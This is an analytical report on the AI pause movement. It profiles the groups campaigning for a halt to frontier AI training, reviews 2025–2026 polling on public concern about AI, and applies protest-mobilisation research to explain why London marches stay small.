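# Public opposition to AI and whether slogans and messaging recruit supporters to the AI pause movement

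## The groups that campaign for an AI pause and what they ask of the public

An AI pause is a halt to training more powerful AI systems until their developers can show that the systems are safe. Training is the stage in which a company builds a model by running vast amounts of data through specialised chips, so a pause would delay new systems without affecting those already in use. Most groups that ask for a pause want governments to agree to it internationally, because a company or country that stopped alone would expect its rivals to continue. Their main reason is existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

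Large majorities in several countries tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, and many people back a pause. The groups that campaign for one, known together as the Pause movement, have hundreds or, at most, thousands of members.

### From an open letter to street protests

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to step in if the laboratories would not. Two months later Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht. The letter inspired the name, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. A handful of people attended the group's first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Meindertsma recruited through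 a server on the chat service Discord and weekly group calls, and individual volunteers in other countries began handing out flyers and writing to politicians.

Campaigners then timed protests around government summits on AI. PauseAI's list of milestones includes a demonstration at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. In June 2025 its supporters gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office and accused the company of breaking its safety commitments.

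PauseAI (2026) asks for more than the letter's signatories, who wanted a pause of at least six months. It wants a pause on the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards are in place, but says it is "not anti-technology" and does not want AI development to stop for good.

### The groups

**PauseAI Global** coordinates national chapters and local groups, which run their own campaigns but share a set of positions and a code of conduct. Maxime Fournes, who worked in deep learning for about ten years, now runs it. The fullest account of its thinking is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a mid-2026 fundraising appeal by da Rui and Fournes, so its figures are the group's own and meant to impress donors. They want a treaty that bans training the most capable systems, with ways to check compliance and a permanent body to enforce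 it. They see the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and say they would back a better one if it appeared, but they think a movement needs one clear demand.

PauseAI argues for a mass movement because even politicians who agree with it need voters behind them. At a conference the group held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, shared its position and asked for more public support. On PauseAI's view, briefings had already persuaded her, but she lacked voters who cared about the issue. The group therefore tries to recruit such voters and make their numbers visible to politicians. Volunteers send personalised emails to their representatives through an online tool that takes under a minute, attend training weekends called PauseCons, and march, mainly to show how many they are.

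By mid-2026 the federation had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. PauseAI France, the first chapter to fund itself, had just over a hundred paying members. The federation had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and its remaining money would last until October 2026. Its largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, according to Goldman. Da Rui and Fournes estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. Only their largest budget, $3.5 million a year, includes paid campaigns. Without that funding, the federation relies on press coverage and volunteers to spread its message.

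**PauseAI US** has been a separate organisation with its own leadership. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who had worked on animal welfare, founded it after the 2023 letter because she saw an approach that nobody was trying, as she told the Future of Life Institute in *Holly Elmore*. It also wants a treaty that would last until "representative oversight" exists and development can continue safely. Its volunteers lobby members of Congress and hold demonstrations, and Elmore vets them and closely controls the message. PauseAI US tells donors that it can do good without ever winning the treaty. It expects most of its effect to come from moving the "Overton window", the range of policies that people in politics regard as discussable, so that milder safety measures become easier to pass. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, which Elmore wrote as 2026 approached, gives a projected yearly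 budget of $440,000, nearly three-quarters of what the federation had spent in three years, along with a staff of three and a goal of raising $1 million in 2026.

By autumn 2026, PauseAI Global had publicly split from PauseAI US, emailing its supporters to say that it no longer endorsed the American group's leadership. Readers quoted the email's central passage and discussed it at length on the forum LessWrong, under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. PauseAI Global criticises what people in the AI industry do but refuses to attack their character: "We do not make humans the problem." It ties this rule to its commitment to nonviolence, and argues that a campaign cannot build a broad movement by shaming people or win over those it vilifies.

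Elmore holds that working for the AI companies is wrong, that defending them is wrong, and that saying so politely would not get a better hearing. "There is no 'right' way to deliver this vital critique," she wrote in a message quoted by one participant. According to another participant's summary, she reasons that the emergency is real, that people find courteous criticism easy to ignore, that an angry confrontation may be the first step to a change of mind, and that public call-outs bring in donations and recruits. Several participants who disliked her manner still thought PauseAI Global's rule was a bad one, because holding people responsible involves judging their character. One person had hesitated to join PauseAI's British chapter because they believed it endorsed Elmore's approach. The claims on both sides about recruitment are based on impressions, with no count of people gained or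 lost.

The split also left Americans without an obvious group to join. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author sides with PauseAI Global and calls the split acrimonious, suggested three options: asking PauseAI Global how soon it will expand into the United States, joining the American group despite its faults, or trying a smaller organisation, Stop the AI Race.

**Stop the AI Race** organises street protests against the competition between AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that the group's March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, where Elmore spoke, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The group is separate from Stop AI, whose founders belonged to PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for wanting to break the law. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices.

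**Pull the Plug** is more an ally of the pause movement than a pause group. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, they want citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people whose decisions on AI would legally bind the government. The group organised a march through London with PauseAI in February 2026. The sign-up page for its own march on 5 December 2026, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, cites copyright theft, surveillance, data centres and harm to marginalised groups, and calls for regulation and democratic oversight, but does not mention extinction.

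Its members also use direct action. In autumn 2026, a few of them unfurled a banner at a London industry dinner where an executive of the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, according to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The group then had about 300 members, most between 20 and 40, and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry. In the same report, Fournes called such tactics "extremely counterproductive".

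**ControlAI** began in 2023 as an offshoot of Conjecture, an AI start-up. It campaigns through advertising and direct approaches to legislators, and holds no demonstrations. It flew a blimp over the 2023 summit and persuaded British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the extinction risk from AI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* rates securing those signatures as the group's most notable achievement. PauseAI's leaders estimate that ControlAI's budget is roughly ten times their own.

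**MIRI**, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a research organisation that was warning of extinction before any of the other groups existed. It drafts proposals for governing AI and runs a pledge drive for a march on Washington. The pledge is an assurance contract, in which people promise to attend a march that will go ahead only if 100,000 sign. This addresses the common worry that few others will turn up to a protest.

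People who do this work think nearly all of it is short of money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026), who founded a grassroots group, considers such organisations very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field.

### Opinion, importance and membership

Polls that ask whether AI is moving too fast measure people's opinions but not salience, which is how important people consider the issue compared with others. Someone can want a pause and still choose a candidate for her views on rents and hospital waiting times. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already agree, and that "what's missing is that it isn't yet extremely important to them."

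Membership is a further step, and campaigners' figures often don't distinguish between the steps before it. A sympathiser agrees with a movement's demand but has done nothing for it. A sign-up has left contact details. Pull the Plug's form, for instance, requires a name, email address and postcode, then offers an optional list of ways to help, from fundraising to "action taking". A member belongs to a group, by paying dues or meeting some other test the group sets. A participant has attended an event or taken some other action, whether or not any group has a record of them.

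The figures for these groups count different kinds of involvement, so they can't be added together. PauseAI receives 200 volunteer applications a month, PauseAI France has a hundred or so paying members, and many of the people who marched through London in February came for other causes. Da Rui and Fournes admit that PauseAI had no way of tracking how many people took part in its campaigns until it adopted the emailing tool in 2026.

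The distinctions can matter a lot to a group's reputation. In April 2026 police arrested a man over an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He had joined PauseAI's public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages there, so a count that treated every account on the server as a supporter would have included him. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore said he had gone no further in the process of joining than the server.

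### What a message can do

Persuasion changes what a person thinks. Suppose a town plans a bypass, and a man who favours it because he expects quieter evenings turns against it when his neighbour shows him that the route runs beside the primary school. Activation gets a person who already agrees to act. Another resident has always opposed the bypass but does nothing until a friend, without making any new argument, calls to say that the council votes on Thursday and offers her a seat in the car.

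Both neighbours also chose a frame, the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. A message about the bypass can put children's safety or public money first, and one about an AI pause can put jobs, children or extinction first. A frame might persuade people without getting them to act, or the reverse. For example, a warning about extinction could convince a reader but leave him with no idea what to do.

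Most people already accept the movement's demand, and campaigners differ on what messaging should then achieve. If Wiblin is right, messages have to make people care more about something they already believe. Elmore doubts that argument has much effect even on the unconvinced. She told the effective altruists, the charity-minded community she had left, that the growing popularity of a pause would change their minds, rather than her winning the debate. Da Rui and Fournes describe public concern as widespread and "almost entirely unorganised", and report that newcomers already arrive faster than the federation as a whole can take them in. On their account, a better slogan would mostly add to the number of people waiting to be taken in, and the money should go to organisers who can find each newcomer something to do.

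## How many people oppose AI and how much it matters to them

### How many say AI is moving too fast

Three polling organisations asked Americans about the pace of AI between February and September 2026, and in each poll 63% to 71% of adults said it is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has the largest sample, 5,119 adults. The online pollster YouGov (2026) asked about pace for *The Economist* in early May and put a similar question to 1,604 adult citizens three weeks later. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the newest poll, for which the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC) interviewed 2,140 adults in late September.

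| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | about 1% |

The six-point fall in YouGov's figure over three weeks probably doesn't reflect a change in opinion. Its answers for early May add up to 100%, so everyone it counted had picked a pace, whereas three weeks later about one person in eight had not. Among those who picked one, 71% said "too fast" in early May and 74% at the end of the month. The same calculation gives 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC, whose respondents were also more likely to say that AI is moving too slowly. Polls by different organisations are a poor guide to trends, but nothing here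 suggests that the majority grew during 2026.

Saying that AI moves too fast is milder than opposing it. When pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad, the results depend a good deal on whether they offer a middle answer. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025 and about level with the 40% of 2023. Only 9% saw more good than harm, and 52% chose equal amounts of both. The negative share is larger in polls without a middle answer. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March telephone poll of 1,397 adults, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, and 34% expected the reverse. An autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more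 data centers*, found that 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good.

Fewer people feel strongly about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were "very" concerned about it and 42% were "somewhat" concerned. In the ABC poll, 17% thought AI was extremely bad for society and 2% thought it was extremely good. Anger may be the best sign that attitudes are hardening. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the National AI Opinion Monitor's July and August survey of 5,154 adults.

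In autumn, the betting site Polymarket posted a much higher figure, saying that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz shared the post, which gave no pollster, sample or question, so readers can't check the number. It also combines support for slowing AI with support for stopping it, which a group asking for a halt needs to keep separate. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September found that most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it. Most also wanted the United States to outpace China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

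British opinion resembles American opinion. Diffusion surveyed 2,911 British adults for its report *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), and 65% said AI is developing too fast. 69% were concerned about its future and 19% were excited. More than half of the concerned group said they were "much more" concerned. They make up about 38% of all British adults, the same share as the Americans who told Quinnipiac they were "very concerned".

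Opinion in continental Europe is less settled. Social Europe, an online magazine, reports a survey in which between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, Poland, France, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral or "don't know" answer about the merits of AI. The Ipsos surveys in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) show that the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks grew between 2022 and 2025 in Germany, France, China and Britain. Neither result concerns the pace of AI development, so they don't refute Wiblin's claim that large majorities in Europe already agree with the campaigners, but they suggest that many of those Europeans don't hold that view strongly.

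### Who is most opposed

Democrats are more negative about AI than Republicans, though the size of the gap varies by poll. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans say AI is developing too quickly. YouGov found a gap of nine points in early May and five at the end of the month. Because the pollsters differ, it is hard to tell whether the parties moved apart over the summer or AP-NORC simply finds a wider gap. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, while Republicans split 51% to 47% in its favour.

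The gap between Democrats and Republicans nearly closes when polls ask about rules for AI instead of feelings about it. The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that polls on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June. The survey, published as *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 72% of each party wanted mandatory safety testing before release.

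Women are more worried about AI than men in every poll here that compares them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, and Quinnipiac found 44% of women and 32% of men very concerned. Social Europe reports that men were more positive about AI in every country surveyed. Men were also about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose an AI pause in a 2023 poll by the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

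Views of AI vary with income mostly at the top. In April 2025, 60% of people in households earning more than $200,000 expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, compared with 38% of all adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). Quinnipiac's March 2026 tables show 39% or 40% "very concerned" in every income band up to $200,000 and 31% above it. In a YouGov poll, 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they rely on, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. A Fox News poll found that 54% of voters in households with incomes of at least $100,000 had a favourable view of AI, compared with 43% of all voters.

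Unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain the hostility to it. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of the people who said they know a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they know hardly anything. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried, almost as high as the share of Americans in general.

Polls disagree about how concern over AI varies with age. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found a wider gap, with 73% of the oldest voters more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. But AP-NORC found more worry about pace among people under 30 than among those over 60 (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Pew, Gallup and Ipsos also found younger people more pessimistic.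 In Pew's survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. In Gallup's, the share of the youngest adults who saw more harm than good in AI rose from 36% to 47% in a year. Quinnipiac found hardly any difference between Generation Z and baby boomers.

Polls disagree about young adults partly because they ask about different things, since a person can fear for her career without minding the pace of AI. But AP-NORC and YouGov asked almost the same question and still got different results. The reason may be how pollsters find people. YouGov and the AI Policy Institute use online panels that people choose to join, while AP-NORC, Pew, Gallup and Ipsos invite people at random. Young people who volunteer for online surveys are perhaps more at ease with technology than those who are invited. Nobody has tested this explanation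 on AI questions, but the split between the pollsters fits it. If it is right, the random samples are more reliable, and young adults are among the people most opposed to AI.

### What the wording of a pause question does

The best-known high figure for public support for a pause comes from *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), by the American polling company Verasight. The company surveyed 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 and found 67% in favour, more than half of them strongly, with 16% against and 17% not sure. It told respondents that "some experts have proposed" a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place", then asked whether they supported the idea.

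The only people in that question are experts who want a pause, and it leaves out possible drawbacks, such as slower medical research or a Chinese lead in AI. The pause in the question is also temporary and comes with a condition that most people like anyway.

Two years earlier, a few weeks after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, Rethink Priorities tried to measure how much such details matter. YouGov had just asked Americans three versions of its question and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. One version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" technology leaders had signed, and briefly explained why others disagreed. It asked 2,444 adults, weighted the answers to match the population, and found 51% in favour, 25% against, 20% neutral and 4% who didn't know.

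Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might account for the lower figure. The opposing argument can't be the whole reason, because one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement against the pause, and 60% still supported it. Some people who mildly supported a pause probably chose the neutral answer. Among respondents who took a side, 67% favoured a pause in the Rethink Priorities poll and 74% in that YouGov version. Even with the sceptically worded question, there were twice as many supporters as opponents, and the wording changed total support by somewhat less than ten points.

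A larger distortion may come from agreement bias, the tendency of some people to say yes to whatever a pollster proposes, particularly on a subject they have thought little about. The usual pause question is prone to this bias because supporting the proposal is the agreeable answer. Rethink Priorities warned of a related problem, "pseudo-opinions", which are answers people make up on the spot when asked.

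In YouGov's end-of-May poll, majorities agreed with both hopeful and worried statements about AI, but not with every statement they were shown. The poll asked people about five statements without saying who had made them. Some 65% agreed with a remark by Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that AI will open up ways of doing things that nobody can imagine today, and the same share said elsewhere in the poll that AI is advancing too quickly. A smaller majority, 54%, agreed with a statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs as earlier technologies did. Only 22% agreed with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50% rejected it.

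Pollsters can reduce agreement bias by making people choose between two positions, so that there is no "yes" to give. The AI Policy Institute did this with three ways of governing the most advanced AI, pairing each with each of the others:

| Choice offered to voters | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
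| A ban on more powerful systems or no regulation | 63% to 17% |

The option that the institute calls an outright ban would bar systems more powerful than today's only until research proves them safe. The Pause movement asks for nearly the same thing, plus an international agreement. 63% of likely voters therefore chose something close to a pause when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% did when the alternative was regulation. Verasight's 67% is near the higher figure, probably because respondents assumed that without a pause there would be no rules. The institute reads the 63% as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

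A cleaner version of the test, on local data centres, kept the wording of the ban the same and varied the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre under no AI-specific rules, 57% chose to keep it out. The share was 38% when the alternative included safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers.

In the same survey, 82% of these voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which amounts to a conditional halt. Yet many of the same people, when asked to choose a few questions apart, preferred standards to a ban. These answers aren't necessarily inconsistent. The ban covered any AI more powerful than today's, which is a broader target than smarter-than-human AI, and a voter may think that standards would achieve the control she wants.

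Campaigners can fairly object that the institute described its mandatory standards as including guardrails that would stop AI from evading human control or helping anyone make biological weapons. A voter who takes that at face value has no reason to want a pause as well. PauseAI argues that a pause has to come first because binding safety standards don't yet exist, and the institute's own report lists, among the arguments for regulation, that keeping AI under human control remains an unsolved problem. None of the forced choices included PauseAI's argument, so the 66% to 21% result measures how voters choose when they believe the standards would work. The poll is also limited by its use of opt-in panels, but its 4.2-point margin of error is far too small to overturn a 45-point gap.

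### What happens when the question mentions a cost

Most poll questions about pausing AI leave out the possible downsides, and the one American politicians mention most is losing ground to China. Some pollsters do include it. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. David Shor, a Democratic pollster quoted by Mowshowitz, found that large majorities in both parties supported immediate government action on AI even after his questions mentioned the risk from China.

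Support for caution therefore holds up when a question mentions a competing goal. These results are weaker evidence of support for a halt, since "careful" development is still development. In the same poll, CBS News found a majority for slowing AI and a majority for outpacing China, but it reported no question that made people choose between them. A pause campaign would have to win the voters who want both. AP-NORC's figures suggest that the public cares more about controlling AI than about competing with China. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

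None of the polls here asked whether people would still want a pause if it hurt their own household, for instance through a weaker economy or the loss of a service they use, so it is unknown how many would.

### Figures for loss of control and extinction

Concern about losing control of AI varies with question wording even more than support for a pause does. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned, and 58% were very or extremely concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults that same month, 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control, according to Futurism. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should make sure someone deals with it.

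In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 48% of 1,690 American adults agreed that they worry about losing control over decisions that affect their own lives. This figure is not comparable with the 85% from Verasight's 2025 survey because the questions differed. The 2025 question was about human oversight of AI in general, and respondents could choose among three levels of concern. The 2026 question was about the respondent's own life, and respondents could only agree or disagree. To show that this fear is holding steady or falling, pollsters would need to ask similar samples the same question at two dates, which none of these polls did.

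Seismic Foundation, a group that wants the public engaged with AI risk, surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries for a report it released in July 2025. Its main message was that the public is ready to mobilise and that people "actually do care about AI, as a matter of social importance". The evidence in its release is about links between AI and things people already care about, such as their children, jobs and mental health. It doesn't measure how many people fear a loss of control, or show whether that number has changed.

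Agreement that AI threatens human survival also depends on the wording. Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI "could pose a threat to humanity's survival". In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. Only 22% agreed with Yudkowsky's flat statement. Agreeing that AI "could pose a threat" means accepting only a possibility, which most people will do.

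Fewer people say AI is likely to cause human extinction when the question sets a time limit. In April 2023, YouGov asked how likely AI was to end the human race, without giving a time frame, and 44% said very or somewhat likely. Later that month, Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. When Rethink Priorities asked people to name the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war.

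### How much it matters

People can be concerned about AI and still give it little thought. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of Americans said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. In a YouGov poll the same month, 46% said they were concerned that AI might end the human race.

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues.

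Roughly 2% of voters both think AI will probably kill everyone and rank it among their top political issues. That is about 8% of the people who expect extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who rank AI that high. Rounding could put the true share of those who expect extinction anywhere from 4% to 11%. By the same rough arithmetic, two-thirds of the voters who rank AI as a top issue don't think extinction is likely, so they must care about it for other reasons.

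This question measures how much AI matters to people relative to other issues, because they can name only two, and choosing AI means leaving out an issue such as prices, health care or immigration. AP-NORC's finding that eight in ten call human control of AI extremely or very important is weaker evidence of that, because respondents were rating goals for AI policy and could call every one important.

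Attention to AI rose quickly in autumn 2026, after a hacking incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and a resignation that spread widely online. Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole year before. It then ranked 22nd of the 39 issues on his list, about level with crime. Mowshowitz, who thinks the political consequences will be dramatic when AI climbs further, still called its salience low. Shor's ranking and The Argument's top-two question measure different things, so the 6% and the 22nd place can't be read as a trend. The share of Americans saying AI is moving too fast hardly changed from poll to poll between February and late September, so the growth over the year was mostly in how much importance people attached to an opinion the majority already held.

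One reason for the low ranking is that people expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. Seventy per cent told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs available, but only 30% of those in work were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. In the ABC poll, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but people split 50% to 49% on whether it was good or bad for them personally. YouGov's respondents were also closely split on the personal effects, and YouGov has found on many other subjects that Americans tend to be more hopeful about their own lives than about other people's.

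Jain argues that voters see the danger as theoretical until it appears in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He cites the same poll, in which voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. This evidence is suggestive at best, since those industries differ from the rest in other ways. Three-quarters of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute expect AI to become a more important political issue, but they may not expect to care more about it themselves.

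Even voters who rank AI as their top issue need a candidate who offers what they want, and the parties give them little to act on. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults said the Democrats would do a better job of handling AI, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither.

About 174 million Americans were registered to vote in 2024, and 6% of that is more than ten million people. Most of them don't expect extinction, and many would choose regulation over a halt. The 2% who both expect extinction and rank AI among their top issues would still be more than three million voters.

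## Why few of those who agree join

On 21 November 2026, around 1,000 people marched through London to demand a halt to the training of more powerful AI. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, and 65% of those Diffusion polled said that AI is developing too fast. Most people who agree with any movement never do anything for it, so this gap is not surprising. Researchers who study protest have a way to work out where people drop out between agreeing and taking part.

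### Four steps between agreeing and marching

In 1987 two Dutch social scientists, Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, published a study of the peace movement's campaign against cruise missiles in the Netherlands. They divided the path to a demonstration into four steps, as van Stekelenburg and Klandermans explain in *The social psychology of protest* (2013). A person first has to sympathise with the cause. She then has to know about the event, usually because someone in the movement has told her. Next she has to want to go, and finally she has to be able to go. A night shift or a sick child can keep even a keen sympathiser at home. Each step draws only on the people who completed the one before, so a campaign that does badly at any one step ends up small.

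*Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people get drawn into movements, reports that 74% of the people Klandermans and Oegema surveyed in the Dutch study opposed the missiles and 4% took part in a large demonstration against them. About one opponent in 18 marched. To take part, an opponent needed contact with the peace movement, friends or acquaintances who meant to go, and a belief that marching would have some effect. Marchers expected to push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race, not to stop the missiles.

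Klandermans called the first step consensus mobilisation and the other three action mobilisation, which is close to the difference between persuasion and activation. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Open Closed Mobilization patterns*, list several parts of activation: telling people what is happening, where and when; making the reasons to go outweigh the reasons to stay at home; and helping people overcome obstacles.

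Another case in the textbook gives a better idea of where sympathisers stop. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania forced more than 150,000 people to leave home for a time. Residents then formed an organisation to keep the plant shut and to monitor the clean-up. Walsh and Warland, who studied the area, found that 13% of the residents who shared those goals took part in the organisation's activities. The other 87% gave their reasons for staying out, and the reasons sort fairly well into the last three steps:

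| Where they stopped | Reasons they gave | Share of those who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation never reached them | Had not heard of it (26%); nobody had invited them (8%) | 34% |
| They did not want to take part | Opposed to joining any group (9%); disliked its tactics (6%); felt politically powerless (5%); thought others could do the work (5%); did not think the problem serious (4%); social pressure (2%); found the issue too technical (2%) | 33% |
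| Something stood in the way | Family and personal preoccupations (18%); money (7%) | 25% |
| Other | | 8% |

In the textbook, all of these people count as free riders, the economists' term for people who leave the work to others because they will benefit either way. Only 5% of them gave a reason like that. The most common answer was that they had never heard of the organisation, even though they lived near a damaged reactor and shared its goals.

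The sorting is rough, because "family preoccupations" can be a polite way of saying that something else mattered more. If half of those answers belong in the middle row, not wanting to take part becomes the largest obstacle. Even so, the figures suggest that apathy doesn't explain the whole loss.

### The London marches compared with the Dutch rate

As of early 2025, PauseAI UK, the Pause movement's British branch, had drawn fewer than 50 people to its largest protest, according to its own review, *One year of PauseAI UK*. Transformer reported that a few dozen people attended the protest at Google DeepMind's office that summer. On 28 February 2026, a march through King's Cross had about 300 people at its peak. Pull the Plug, the co-organiser, counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards, and PauseAI (2026) said "more than 300" in its press release. PauseAI UK thought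 the two groups had turned out in equal numbers, so its own contingent may have been about 150.

Reports of turnout at the November march differ more. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) and Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, both put it at roughly 1,000, but neither identifies who did the counting. Mills adds that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which includes interviews with marchers, mentions only "hundreds". Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion brought out hundreds more for a march to Downing Street.

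The branch says attendance has doubled about every seven months, a trend it calls "(very) roughly" exponential. Growth from 300 to 1,000 in just under nine months would mean doubling about every five months. If "hundreds" meant 600, attendance doubled once in those nine months. The trend rests on a few marches and several people's estimates, so either rate could easily be right.

To see how far 1,000 falls short of the Dutch figure, suppose that British supporters of a pause marched at the same rate as Dutch opponents of the missiles, 4 for every 74. Diffusion asked British adults about the pace of AI, not about a pause, so the comparison has to use four American answers from the polls described earlier, ordered from the loosest test of support to the strictest.

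| Test of support | Share of Americans polled | British adults, at the same share | Marchers at the Dutch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back a temporary pause (Verasight) | 67% | 37 million | 2 million |
| Back a pause, after hearing that some disagree (Rethink Priorities) | 51% | 28 million | 1.5 million |
| Prefer a ban on more powerful AI to safety standards (AI Policy Institute) | 21% | 12 million | 620,000 |
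| Expect extinction and rank AI among their top two issues (The Argument) | 2% | 1.1 million | 60,000 |

The November march was 60 times too small for the strictest test and 2,000 times too small for the loosest. At the Dutch rate, about 18,500 supporters would produce 1,000 marchers, but the march took place in a country that probably has millions of supporters.

The Dutch rate is a demanding standard, though, because even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population (Klandermans 2015, *Collective Action*). The missile campaign could also press a national government about weapons on Dutch soil, and it drew on local organisations in some places and an existing counterculture in others. The Dutch 4% is based on what people reported in a survey, whereas the London figures are crowd estimates. Most British supporters would also have to travel a long way to march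 in London.

Counting marchers also misses people who take part in other ways. Klandermans reports that between 2002 and 2010, 6% to 7% of people in 16 European countries said they had been on a lawful demonstration in the past year, while 25% or 26% had signed a petition. If the same ratio held for a pause, about four people would sign something for every one who marched. The British movement would still be far below even the strictest line of the table.

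Turnout alone can't show at which step supporters dropped out, because it counts only the people who came. But if the march's organisers reached fewer than half of the people who favour a pause, they lost more people at that step than at all the later ones combined. It seems very unlikely that they reached close to half. The branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. It relies on search engines and a memorable name to bring worried people to it, and leaves mass publicity to others. Its director, Joseph Miller, said in a news story republished by Formosa Deportiva that people came up to talk every few minutes when he handed out flyers outside Brixton tube station, and that it was the easiest flyering the group had done. At 20 conversations an hour, a million conversations would take volunteers 50,000 hours.

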